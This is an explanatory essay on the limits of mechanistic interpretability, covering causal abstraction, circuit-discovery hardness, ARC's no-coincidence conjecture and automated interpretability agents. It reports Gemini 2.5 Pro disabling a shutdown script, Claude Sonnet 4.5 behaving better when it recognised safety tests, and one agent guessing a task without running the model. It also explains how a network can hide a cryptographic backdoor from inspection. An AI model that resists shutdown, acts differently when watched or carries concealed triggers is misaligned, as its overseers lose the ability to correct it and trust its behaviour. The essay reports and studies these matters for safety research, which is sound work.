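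The test means little if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Suppose someone claims that the small network above has computed whether x and y differ before any of its neurons fire, when it holds only x and y. A map can turn (x, y) into (d, y), where d is 1 if x and y differ and 0 otherwise. The map is reversible, because d and y together determine x. If the input is (0, 0) and the researcher changes d to 1, translating back gives (1, 0), and the network answers "different", as the claim predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted answer, so the claim passes the test, but only because the map does the comparison that the claim attributes to the network.

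Sutter and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly weak conditions, for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two perfectly. One condition is that a layer's activations are different for every input, so that no information has been lost. Another is that the rest of the network can produce every possible output from that layer. A powerful enough map can then rearrange the activations into whatever the algorithm requires.

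Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. Untrained Pythia language models, with random weights, matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task on 100% of swaps. The smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task, matched it too. Earlier researchers had found that an algorithm for a simpler task, judging whether pairs of objects are equal, was easier to locate in a network's first layer than in later ones. That difference disappeared when Sutter and colleagues allowed more complicated maps, so it may have been due to the maps as much as to the network.

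Most researchers already restrict the maps to linear functions, which avoids the problem. This assumes that networks store information along directions, but some information seems to lie on curves, such as the position of Goodfire's simulated car, and a linear map may miss it. Since an unrestricted map can find something that isn't there, an intermediate restriction might help, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose one.

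Comparison with a random network would at least catch the worst cases, since a map that works equally well on the trained and random networks is not evidence of what training produced. The map's complexity is also informative. As training on the indirect-object task went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that the network was performing more of the computation previously done by the map. Compact proofs similarly penalize complicated translations, because they would make the proof longer.

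### When rival descriptions matter

Having several valid descriptions of a network is not always a problem. Two programmers can write different source code that compiles to the same binary, and a reader could learn what the program does from either version. If two descriptions of a network predict the same behavior for every input and every change to its parts, researchers can use whichever is more convenient.

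Rival explanations that agree only on the test data are more dangerous. In Drori's experiment, for example, the two ways of choosing "him" gave different results only when both people were the same gender. Someone checking a model for sabotage cares most about unfamiliar situations, where rival explanations are most likely to disagree.

Researchers could drop the requirement that an explanation be unique and ask only that it predict the network's behaviour and help people change it. This is sensible for many practical purposes, but it makes calling an explanation "complete" harder to justify, because two explanations can predict equally well in the cases tested so far and still make incompatible predictions about new ones. Testing the network where those predictions differ is more useful than arguing about which explanation is simpler.

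### The cost of finding a circuit

The small network has only 16 selections of neurons to try. The number doubles with each extra neuron, so at 300 neurons it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether any method could always be much faster than trying every selection. They assumed that the researcher can see every weight, so the difficulty they found does not come from limited access to the network.

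One of their questions is whether a given multilayer network contains a circuit, no larger than a set size, that matches the whole network's output on one given input. Without the size limit, the answer would always be yes, because the whole network would count as a circuit.

This problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a quick method for solving one would give a quick method for solving them all. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

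The question becomes harder if the circuit has to match the network on every input. Even checking a proposed circuit may be impractical, since 100 binary inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues show that this version is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that covers questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, the two agree?" If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

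Small circuits can also be hard to find. Trying every set of 10 neurons in GPT-3 would take about 10⁶⁰ attempts, because the number of sets grows roughly as the tenth power of the number of neurons. A fixed-parameter method would avoid this. Its running time could grow very fast with the size of the circuit, but only moderately with the size of the network. Adolfi and colleagues show that many of their questions have no such method for the quantities they considered, assuming that FPT ≠ W[1]. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP and amounts to saying that no fixed-parameter method can find k people who all know one another in a large social network.

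Some useful questions are easy to answer, however. A researcher can quickly find every neuron that fires on all the inputs in one list and none in another by running the network on both lists. It is also easy to find a circuit for a given input with at least one essential neuron. The researcher removes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were left just before the last removal form a working circuit, and the last neuron removed is essential to it.

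Finding such a circuit takes little compute, but the circuit may be far from the smallest, and it depends on the order of removal, perhaps as much as on the network. In the four-neuron network, a program that tries to remove A first and then B ends up with C and D. If it tries C first and then D, it ends up with A and B.

### What the October 2026 refutation changes

*Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh) explains that P ≠ NP would rule out quick methods for NP-complete problems but would not show how slow the best method has to be. Computer scientists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for that. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Under ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with n.

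In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). Lower bounds that rest on ETH alone are therefore no longer justified. The practical gain is small, however. For a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from a million to about 270,000, and no computer could finish either calculation.

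The hardness results for circuits do not assume ETH. Those that assume P ≠ NP are unaffected, because P versus NP remains open. The fixed-parameter results are slightly weaker than they were, because ETH had been one reason to believe their assumption. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum note in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem* that ETH implies there is no fixed-parameter method for finding the k mutual acquaintances. That argument fails if ETH is false, but this doesn't show that such a method exists.

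### Behaviour hidden on purpose

Hardness proofs only show that some difficult networks exist. Cryptography provides ways to build them deliberately.

Suppose someone builds a network that behaves normally unless the input contains two numbers, each greater than 1, whose product is a stored number. If the stored number is 8,633, a patient inspector will find 89 and 97. If it has 617 digits, no published method can find the factors on today's computers in a reasonable time, though the person who chose them knows them. The inspector could test the network for centuries without seeing it misbehave.

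Reading the weights helps in this case. An inspector who found the multiplication and the comparison would know that the network had a lock, even without knowing how to open it, and could refuse to use the network or remove the lock. This is a strong argument for reverse engineering, since it can reveal something that no feasible amount of testing would.

Cryptographers can scramble a program so that it still works but its code reveals almost nothing about how. A large enough neural network can run such a program, so in principle someone could build a network with a harmful response that no efficient inspection would reveal, even with access to every weight. Constructions like this depend on assumptions that certain problems are hard, and these assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP. The hiding fails if P = NP, and it could fail even if P ≠ NP, because a problem can be hard in the worst case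 but easy in the cases that cryptographers use.

No reverse engineering method can guarantee success on every network an adversary might supply. A guarantee would require some information about where the network came from.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from a more hopeful idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggests that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π, although nobody has proved it. According to Gowers, they believe this because there is no sign of a reason for the digits to be uneven, and unevenness without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence.

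ARC turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are sequences of simple logical operations that can run backwards. Suppose a circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It would be striking if no input ending in n zeros gave an output that also ends in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so one would expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance of having none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with none presumably has something in its structure that prevents them.

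The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice. The program accepts every circuit with the property when given suitable advice, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice serves as an explanation, though it need not be human-readable.

ARC's program can wrongly accept some circuits as long as it rejects 99% of random ones. This tolerance matters because if the program never accepted a circuit without the property, the advice would be a short proof that no such input exists, and most complexity theorists doubt that all facts of this kind have short proofs.

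Hilton explains why the property has to be so unlikely. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about 10 will happen, and nobody should look for a reason behind each one. The conjecture covers coincidences that happen much more often than this counting allows. Hilton adds that ARC would have to abandon this form of the conjecture if the property were not rare among random circuits.

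There is little direct evidence either way. Eric Neyman, also of ARC, reports that when small circuits were generated to have the property, the reason for it was obvious from looking at them. One would expect the reason to be easiest to see in small circuits. A sceptic, awestover, expects in *refuting NCP* that the principle holds for many compressible systems, but not in general. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, which would make it more ambitious than it looks.

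The conjecture is that an explanation of the network's behavior exists and is easy to check. A hidden lock does not refute this, because the person who built the lock knows why the network behaves as it does and could give the checking program the key or the random choices used in the scrambling. But cryptography makes the explanation hard for anyone else to find, and reverse engineering requires finding it.

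The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the conjecture in 2023. *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes ARC's belief in it as "partly load-bearing" for its wider programme, but ARC later stopped working on it directly. In 2025, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, it turned to the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. The new conjecture, stated in *Low probability estimation*, is that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything that sampling can, at least as well. ARC's challenge to estimate the error rate of its 432-parameter network tests this idea.

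The new goal is easier to measure, but meeting it gives a weaker guarantee about hidden behaviour. If only inputs containing a particular 128-bit string trigger a behaviour, a random input will trigger it about once in 10³⁸ tries. Sampling will almost certainly not find it, so a method that only matches sampling may miss it too.

### From worst cases to ordinary training

Worst-case results often don't predict how hard a problem is in practice. 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve very large instances of it when checking chip designs. Those instances have structure that solvers can exploit, and trained networks may have such structure too. The maps that Sutter and colleagues needed became simpler as training went on, which is some evidence for this.

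Training is also unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by accident. It changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to reduce the errors on the training data. A nearly correct lock does nothing useful, so training can't build one through small improvements. If the key never appears in the data, even a finished lock wouldn't reduce the errors. This argument doesn't apply if someone edits the weights after training or puts examples of a secret trigger into the data.

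A network can be hard to explain even when nobody has hidden anything in it. Most neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network, for example, are still unexplained. The hardness of finding the smallest circuit doesn't rule out a complete explanation, which has to cover the whole network anyway. But that explanation must also be readable, and these theorems don't establish whether networks produced by ordinary training have a readable description.

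## Whether people could use so large a description

Any readable description of a large language model would be enormous, and people may not be able to do much with it. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues on these grounds that researchers should plan as if reverse engineering will fail.

### The argument from size

The commentary's argument has four steps:

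1. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can work with takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, and the weights are unlikely to shrink that far.
2. If they could, a far smaller model could probably do the same job, and nobody would have needed the large one.
3. Milder compression is possible, but it loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which is often where the danger lies.
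4. Scientists study other complex systems from above. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and AI researchers should likewise start with large-scale patterns.

The commentary is right that no paragraph will ever explain a whole language model. No paragraph could explain the whole tax code either, but accountants can use it because they know roughly how it fits together and can look up the part that applies. A complete account of a network would have to work the same way, as a long reference that people consult in parts.

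Much of that reference might be facts, which a reader doesn't need to memorise. A telephone directory has a huge number of entries, but one sentence explains how to use it. Someone who understands how a model retrieves the capital of a state doesn't have to read all 50 capitals. Facts and mechanisms aren't always easy to separate, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the last digit of a sum using units for particular pairs of digits, so part of its mechanism is a table. That table is easy to summarise because it follows a rule. If a table followed no rule and each entry changed the model's behaviour differently, the reference would have to include the whole table.

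A short explanation of a large model doesn't necessarily make the model unnecessary, because the explanation can leave out information needed to replace it. "The model looks up the capital of whichever country the user names" may be a good explanation, but running it requires a list of capitals. Labels can also be short because they rely on what the reader already knows. The label "Titanic" is one word, but it would be much longer if it had to include everything the model associates with the ship. In some cases a much smaller model could replace the large one. For example, the modular addition network has 226,000 parameters, but its algorithm fits into three lines of trigonometry.

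The commentary also quotes a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. His argument is good against a short list of rules but weaker against thousands of simple steps that build on one another, which is how the curve detectors in InceptionV1 work.

The point about rare cases is much harder to answer. All the methods that make large models readable leave something out, and the models predict text noticeably worse without it. A long reference has more room for rare cases than a summary does, but the reader has to know where to look. In Nanda's example of the neurons for pointed objects and socks, both entries could be correct, but a reader who looked up "takeover" would find neither.

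The comparison with the weather works less well. Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because the molecules are interchangeable and their differences average out, but neurons are not interchangeable, and someone checking a model for sabotage cares more about exceptions than averages. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which works until the gas condenses into a liquid. Predicting that exception requires a theory of the molecules.

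Olah also thinks that searching from the top down makes it easy to find what you expected to find. If a researcher looks for a dog-head detector in an image model, a layer that so far detects only snouts, fur and eyes already contains enough information to predict dog heads very accurately, so the researcher will "find" the detector one layer too early. Still, studying a model from the top down can be useful without being exact. The commentary recommends representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and changes them, and reports that its author's team has used it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

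### An estimate of the reading time

The Chinese developer Qwen lists the files for Qwen3-32B at 65.5 gigabytes, which is well under a terabyte but still far too much to read. The model has 64 layers, according to Partimus' *qwen3 32b*, and its published configuration gives each layer 25,600 neurons. That makes 1,638,400 neurons, or about 3.3 million neuron poles. The table shows how long several tasks would take one person working 2,000 hours a year.

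| Task | Items | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every pole, at one minute each | 3.3 million | 55,000 | 27 |
| Label every pole, at one hour each | 3.3 million | 3.3 million | 1,600 |
| Read the finished labels, at ten words each and 250 words a minute | 33 million words | 2,200 | 1 |
| Check one in 1,000 pairs of neurons in different layers, at one minute each | 1.3 billion | 22 million | 11,000 |

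Labelling the poles looks manageable. A team of 50 could do it in about seven months if one minute per pole is enough to read some examples and write down a phrase. Often it won't be, since one team spent months on ten curve detectors. The labels would take up around 200 megabytes, about 0.3% of the size of the weights. One person could read them all in just over a year, but wouldn't remember most of them.

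The main difficulty is the number of connections. Any neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, which gives about 1.3 trillion pairs. I arbitrarily assumed that one in 1,000 of these is worth checking, and the true share could be much higher or lower. The estimate also leaves out attention heads and any effect that requires three or more neurons acting together.

Answering a narrow question takes much less reading, but it can still take a lot. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges for one grammar task. Reading them at one minute per edge would take most of a working year.

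### Structure above the neurons

Olah responds to these numbers by arguing that nobody should have to read a network one neuron at a time. Mathematicians can in principle reduce their proofs to axioms but don't work that way, and programmers rarely think about machine instructions. Olah sees features and circuits as a similar foundation, which researchers can return to when they need to check claims about larger structures.

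The simplest larger structure is a feature family, a group of features that differ in only one or two respects, such as curve detectors at different orientations. Some language models appear to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. If a model had one for each of 1,000 tokens in each of 50 languages, it would have 50,000 such neurons, but a list of the tokens and a list of the languages would describe them all. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand because its entries share a common structure.

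Networks may also group their features by location. When designers split part of an image model into separate branches, similar neurons form in the same branch. A small experiment found signs of the same organisation in the weights of a model without branches. If related features generally connect more strongly to each other than to unrelated ones, people could use the weights to map the network.

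If every pole in Qwen3-32B belonged to a family of 100, there would be about 33,000 families, and labelling them at a minute each would take 14 weeks instead of 27 years. That assumption is very uncertain, because most of Olah's examples come from image models. In 2023 Olah said that superposition was hiding similar structure in language models. If Cammarata is right that superposition is much less common than people thought, the structure should be easier to find, and its absence would need another explanation.

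Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason, which is that understanding some parts of a network makes the others easier to understand. *I Can See Everything* quotes a comparison with jigsaws and crosswords, in which each piece you fill in limits what the others can be. Cammarata therefore thinks it may be easier to map everything and then look up deception than to search for deception among unlabelled neurons.

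This is plausible, but a crossword works because every answer has to fit the letters that cross it. Neuron labels constrain each other like this only if researchers know how the neurons connect, and working that out takes the most effort. A wrong label can also lead researchers to mislabel neighbouring neurons. If understanding does compound, the last neurons to be labelled should be the easiest, apart from a few strange ones. Researchers could test the idea by labelling half of a model's neurons and checking whether that makes their labels for the other half more accurate.

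### AI systems that do the reading

The estimates are very different if AI does the work instead of people. *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports that AI agents could carry out much of Cammarata's kind of analysis. Transluce has already produced automatic descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These averaged 0.61 on Transluce's own quality measure, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons.

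How well automatic labelling works depends on the network as well as the labeller. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons and then use each description to predict which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time for a model that allows few neurons to be active at once, but only 66.7% of the time for an ordinary model of the same width.

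Grouping the nodes in an attribution graph can take a researcher one or two hours, but it is now also cheap to automate. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe each node in graphs of Gemma-2-2B and sort the descriptions into groups. A graph with about 585 nodes cost around 60 cents, or roughly 0.1 cents per node. At that price, labelling every pole in Qwen3-32B would cost about $3,300, and checking 1.3 billion pairs would cost about $1.3 million. The work would no longer take thousands of years, although a proper check of a connection would need an experiment and cost more.

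The automatic groups were about as good as human ones by the paper's measures. Given a description of a group, another model correctly picked out which of ten nodes belonged to it 67% of the time for groups made by people and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. The test may favour the automatic groups, because it rewards putting nodes with similar descriptions together. A person might group two nodes that look different but do the same job on a given prompt.

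Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions like the one about the state containing Dallas. The program found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and strengthening it made the right answer more likely. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about. This isn't surprising, because the program doesn't use information about where each node is in the network or how the nodes influence each other.

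Explaining what a circuit's parts do is harder than labelling them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits whose workings were already known. For each part, the agent made observations, proposed a hypothesis and tested it with an experiment. The best agent chose the right one of five roles for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always answering "mapper", the most common role. Another agent correctly described the overall task for 83% of the circuits.

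Khan and colleagues then tested the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight of the circuit's ten parts right and the other two partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been the best at describing whole tasks in the small circuits, got seven of the ten wrong. It tended to assume that a part caused the answer when the part's activity was only correlated with it. So a good score on small artificial circuits is a poor guide to how an agent will do on a real one.

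The agents were mostly good at forming hypotheses and worse at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a general coding tool and no fixed procedure, it intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

Testing hypotheses seems to help. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) found that agents that tested competing explanations produced better labels than a model that wrote a label in one go. But in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that an agent that ran its own experiments on six published circuits had no consistent advantage over a system that didn't. However, they scored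 both systems by how closely they matched the human explanations, and Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both, had memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the indirect-object circuit, it could list the heads and their jobs without running any experiments.

The human answers weren't always right either. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. They suggest a test that needs no human answer: swap the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job and see whether the model's predictions change. Groups made by experts generally did better on this test than the agent's groups did on average, and both did better than random groups.

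Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation vector in words, without first breaking it into parts. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, one copy of the model turns the vector into a few English phrases, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from those phrases. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. The rebuilt vectors capture about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations at one layer.

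Šekrst and Geld object that the text only has to identify the vector, not explain it. A library shelfmark, for example, identifies a book exactly but may reveal very little about its plot. Anthropic's researchers have some evidence that the text can be meaningful. They took a description of Claude planning to end a line with "rabbit", changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the vector and used the difference to steer the model. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This result supports only that description, so each of the others needs its own test.

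### Whether an AI's explanation counts as human understanding

An AI system might one day have a complete and correct account of a network, but one that no person could read. Olah compares automated interpretability to the four colour theorem, which computers proved in a way that people can't follow. Many mathematicians dislike the proof, and Olah admits he feels similarly about having AI interpret AI. The more serious worry is whether people could trust the AI's account, since an AI that is itself unsafe, or has the same blind spots as the network, may miss what they wanted it to find.

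People could check a sample of the explanation, but sampling measures average accuracy and is bad at finding rare problems. Suppose 50 of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million poles take part in some hidden behaviour. A person who checks 1,000 random poles has about a 1.5% chance of seeing any of those 50. Seeing one might not reveal the behaviour either, because its label could be perfectly accurate.

People arguably understand a network with an AI's help if they can ask about any part, follow the answer and test it with an experiment. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but people as a group do. Someone who can only accept the AI's verdict has a reason to trust the network but doesn't understand it. That could still be very valuable, especially if a simple program can check the verdict, as with a formal proof. Olah would prefer interpretability that people can do entirely by themselves,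 if possible, but also sees potential in having AI speed up the research while people verify the important parts.

### The dispute over the goal

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Instead, it would work on practical problems in AI safety, use whatever method was simplest, and measure its progress on objective tasks. The team still thought some people should pursue the ambitious goal, but as one bet among many.

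Much of the team's reasoning came from its work on sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 on. It often measured progress by reconstruction error, without knowing how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. It learned far more from practical tests such as detecting harmful intent. It also thought powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, which would leave less time for research that might not be useful until much later.

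The DeepMind team's main example of the research it wanted was a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. The model's rate of bad behaviour in some safety tests had fallen to zero, partly because the model could tell that they were tests. The researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour, although the DeepMind team doubted this. Either way, the researchers learned that the original result was misleading without reverse engineering the model.

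Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

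One critic of the pivot replied that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them, and asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin having to provide one first. The team accepted that this might be true of some basic science, but thought that researchers already favoured such work because they enjoyed it, so a little more pragmatism would help.

Leo Gao argued for continuing. He compared practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value gives a small clue, but together they can mislead. A debugger shows what the program is doing, and programmers who use one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. This kind of view would matter most for a model that hides its intentions, since two very different explanations could predict the same behaviour.

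Gao also argued that unless researchers understand why a safety method works, they won't know when it will stop working on future systems. He hoped they could first build a readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use what they learned to build a readable GPT-2. He conceded that fully understanding networks might be impossible, but thought the benefits were large enough to justify trying.

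Someone replying to Gao asked what "fully" could mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system, the goal looks unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and a person can't hold all of it. Someone answering one question at a time might need to look up only the relevant parts, but to be certain of the answer, they would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which would again require understanding all the detail.

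A strong objection to a long reference that people consult in parts is that looking things up can answer "How does the model add these numbers?" but not "Does anything in the model ever cause sabotage?" In 2023, Olah hoped that a complete list of features would let researchers go through everything that could affect the answer to a question like the second. A computer could do this, so human memory isn't necessarily the limit. It is harder to state precisely what to look for and to rule out harmful combinations of features, and nobody can yet do either for a large language model.

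Gao's defenders could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from practical methods, though not certain. The reply also discusses this weaker goal. Its writer had once been more hopeful, but self-repair and attention heads that oppose the right answer had made even this goal hard to reach in practice. The writer also wondered how pursuing it would differ from the pragmatic approach, but still liked most of the ambitious research and thought much of it more likely to remain useful for very different future systems.

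Researchers have become more optimistic since then, though not all of them have changed their minds. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, written shortly before Cammarata's essay, describes the field as having given up hope of finding one technique for everything and starting to feel exciting again. Cammarata now thinks that studying neurons and their connections directly might be most of what researchers need, possibly soon, but calls this highly speculative. In October 2026, Nanda thought Cammarata's essay did not significantly change the big picture. Nanda's team and Gao both want some people to work on complete reverse engineering, and much of their disagreement is about how many people should do so.

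## When a network's concepts are not human concepts

Even if someone split a network into exactly the right parts and had plenty of time to read about each one, the account could be unreadable. Training favours any property that helps the network predict text or win games, whether or not people have a word for it. For example, one part might respond to a particular mixture of spelling, tone and position in the sentence that nobody has had a reason to name.

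Sometimes a network's concept resembles a human one but has different boundaries. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the people holding them. "Fish" would be a reasonable label for such a detector, but it would mislead a reader about how the detector responds to a photograph of a fish in the sea. Similarly, InceptionV1's V-shape neuron groups cats with cars.

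*DECODE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder latent that seemed to fire on every word beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own latent. That boundary may come from the autoencoder rather than the network, since absorption produces this kind of gap.

Other concepts are new to people, but people can learn them. Researchers understood how a small transformer does modular addition only after reverse engineering it, although the trigonometry it uses is centuries old. The chess program AlphaZero learned some concepts that were new even to experts.

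Nobody has found a concept that people definitely cannot learn. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that adversarial examples may be beyond human reasoning. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's response, and nobody can explain why that word matters. They also say that nobody yet understands the idea behind a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. But people may have failed to learn these things so far only because the teaching was bad. A more likely candidate is a property that depends on thousands of small cues and has no shorter description. A person could read the list of cues and check one case with a calculator, but would never learn to recognise the property.

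### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

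AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In any position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations along which the selected line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. They chose the sparsest such direction to leave out irrelevant information. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of slightly different strength chose different best moves.

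Most of the directions they found were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters:

1. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
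2. They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from activations on AlphaZero's own games, and then from activations on human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

About 1.7% of the candidates passed both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts without being told what they were. Each player solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

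| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment was so small that one puzzle changes most players' scores by about eight percentage points. The players may also have learned only that AlphaZero often plays strange moves, which would help with any of its puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong already look for unusual ideas. The experiment with people also lacked the comparison with random positions that was used with earlier versions of AlphaZero. The result would be much easier to interpret if a few grandmasters had studied random AlphaZero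 positions.

One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn attacked it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, though the detour looks pointless. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

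The researchers describe this concept roughly as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That could describe much good chess, and they admit that their descriptions may miss some of the concept's depth. Yet the player who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. People can apparently learn a concept from examples even when nobody can write a useful label for it. A computational graph with a node like this might need a set of puzzles in place of a label, and only a strong player could read it.

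The study tested only the few concepts that passed the filters, so it can't show what share of all AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. A chess program can also supply the right answer to every puzzle, an advantage that researchers studying language models lack.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should invent words for machine concepts instead of borrowing human ones. A borrowed word encourages people to assume that the two concepts match. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. A made-up name would have reminded researchers that whatever the neuron tracked probably differed from human sentiment in ways they had not yet discovered.

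Researchers tested a way of teaching a new word to Google's Gemma. They added the word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents it, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts containing the word. The rest of the model stayed the same, so Gemma behaved exactly as before when the word wasn't used.

One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for long answers. Gemma never produced an answer of the requested length with "ensure", but it often did with the new word. Another new word was a request for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always answered 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of guessing a randomly chosen number within 100 tries. Random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

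Those two words teach human concepts to a model, while a third was trained to capture one of the model's own concepts. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Asking for an answer that was "extremely" this word produced an effusive tiramisu recipe, and asking for one that was "extremely not" this word produced a refusal. Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. The word gives people a way to refer to what Gemma scores highly, but the researchers still had to read the responses to find out what that was.

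In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain its new words. They checked each explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples. Gemma's explanations closed 83%, so they were mostly accurate, but its explanation of a word that made it say "like" a lot closed only 32%.

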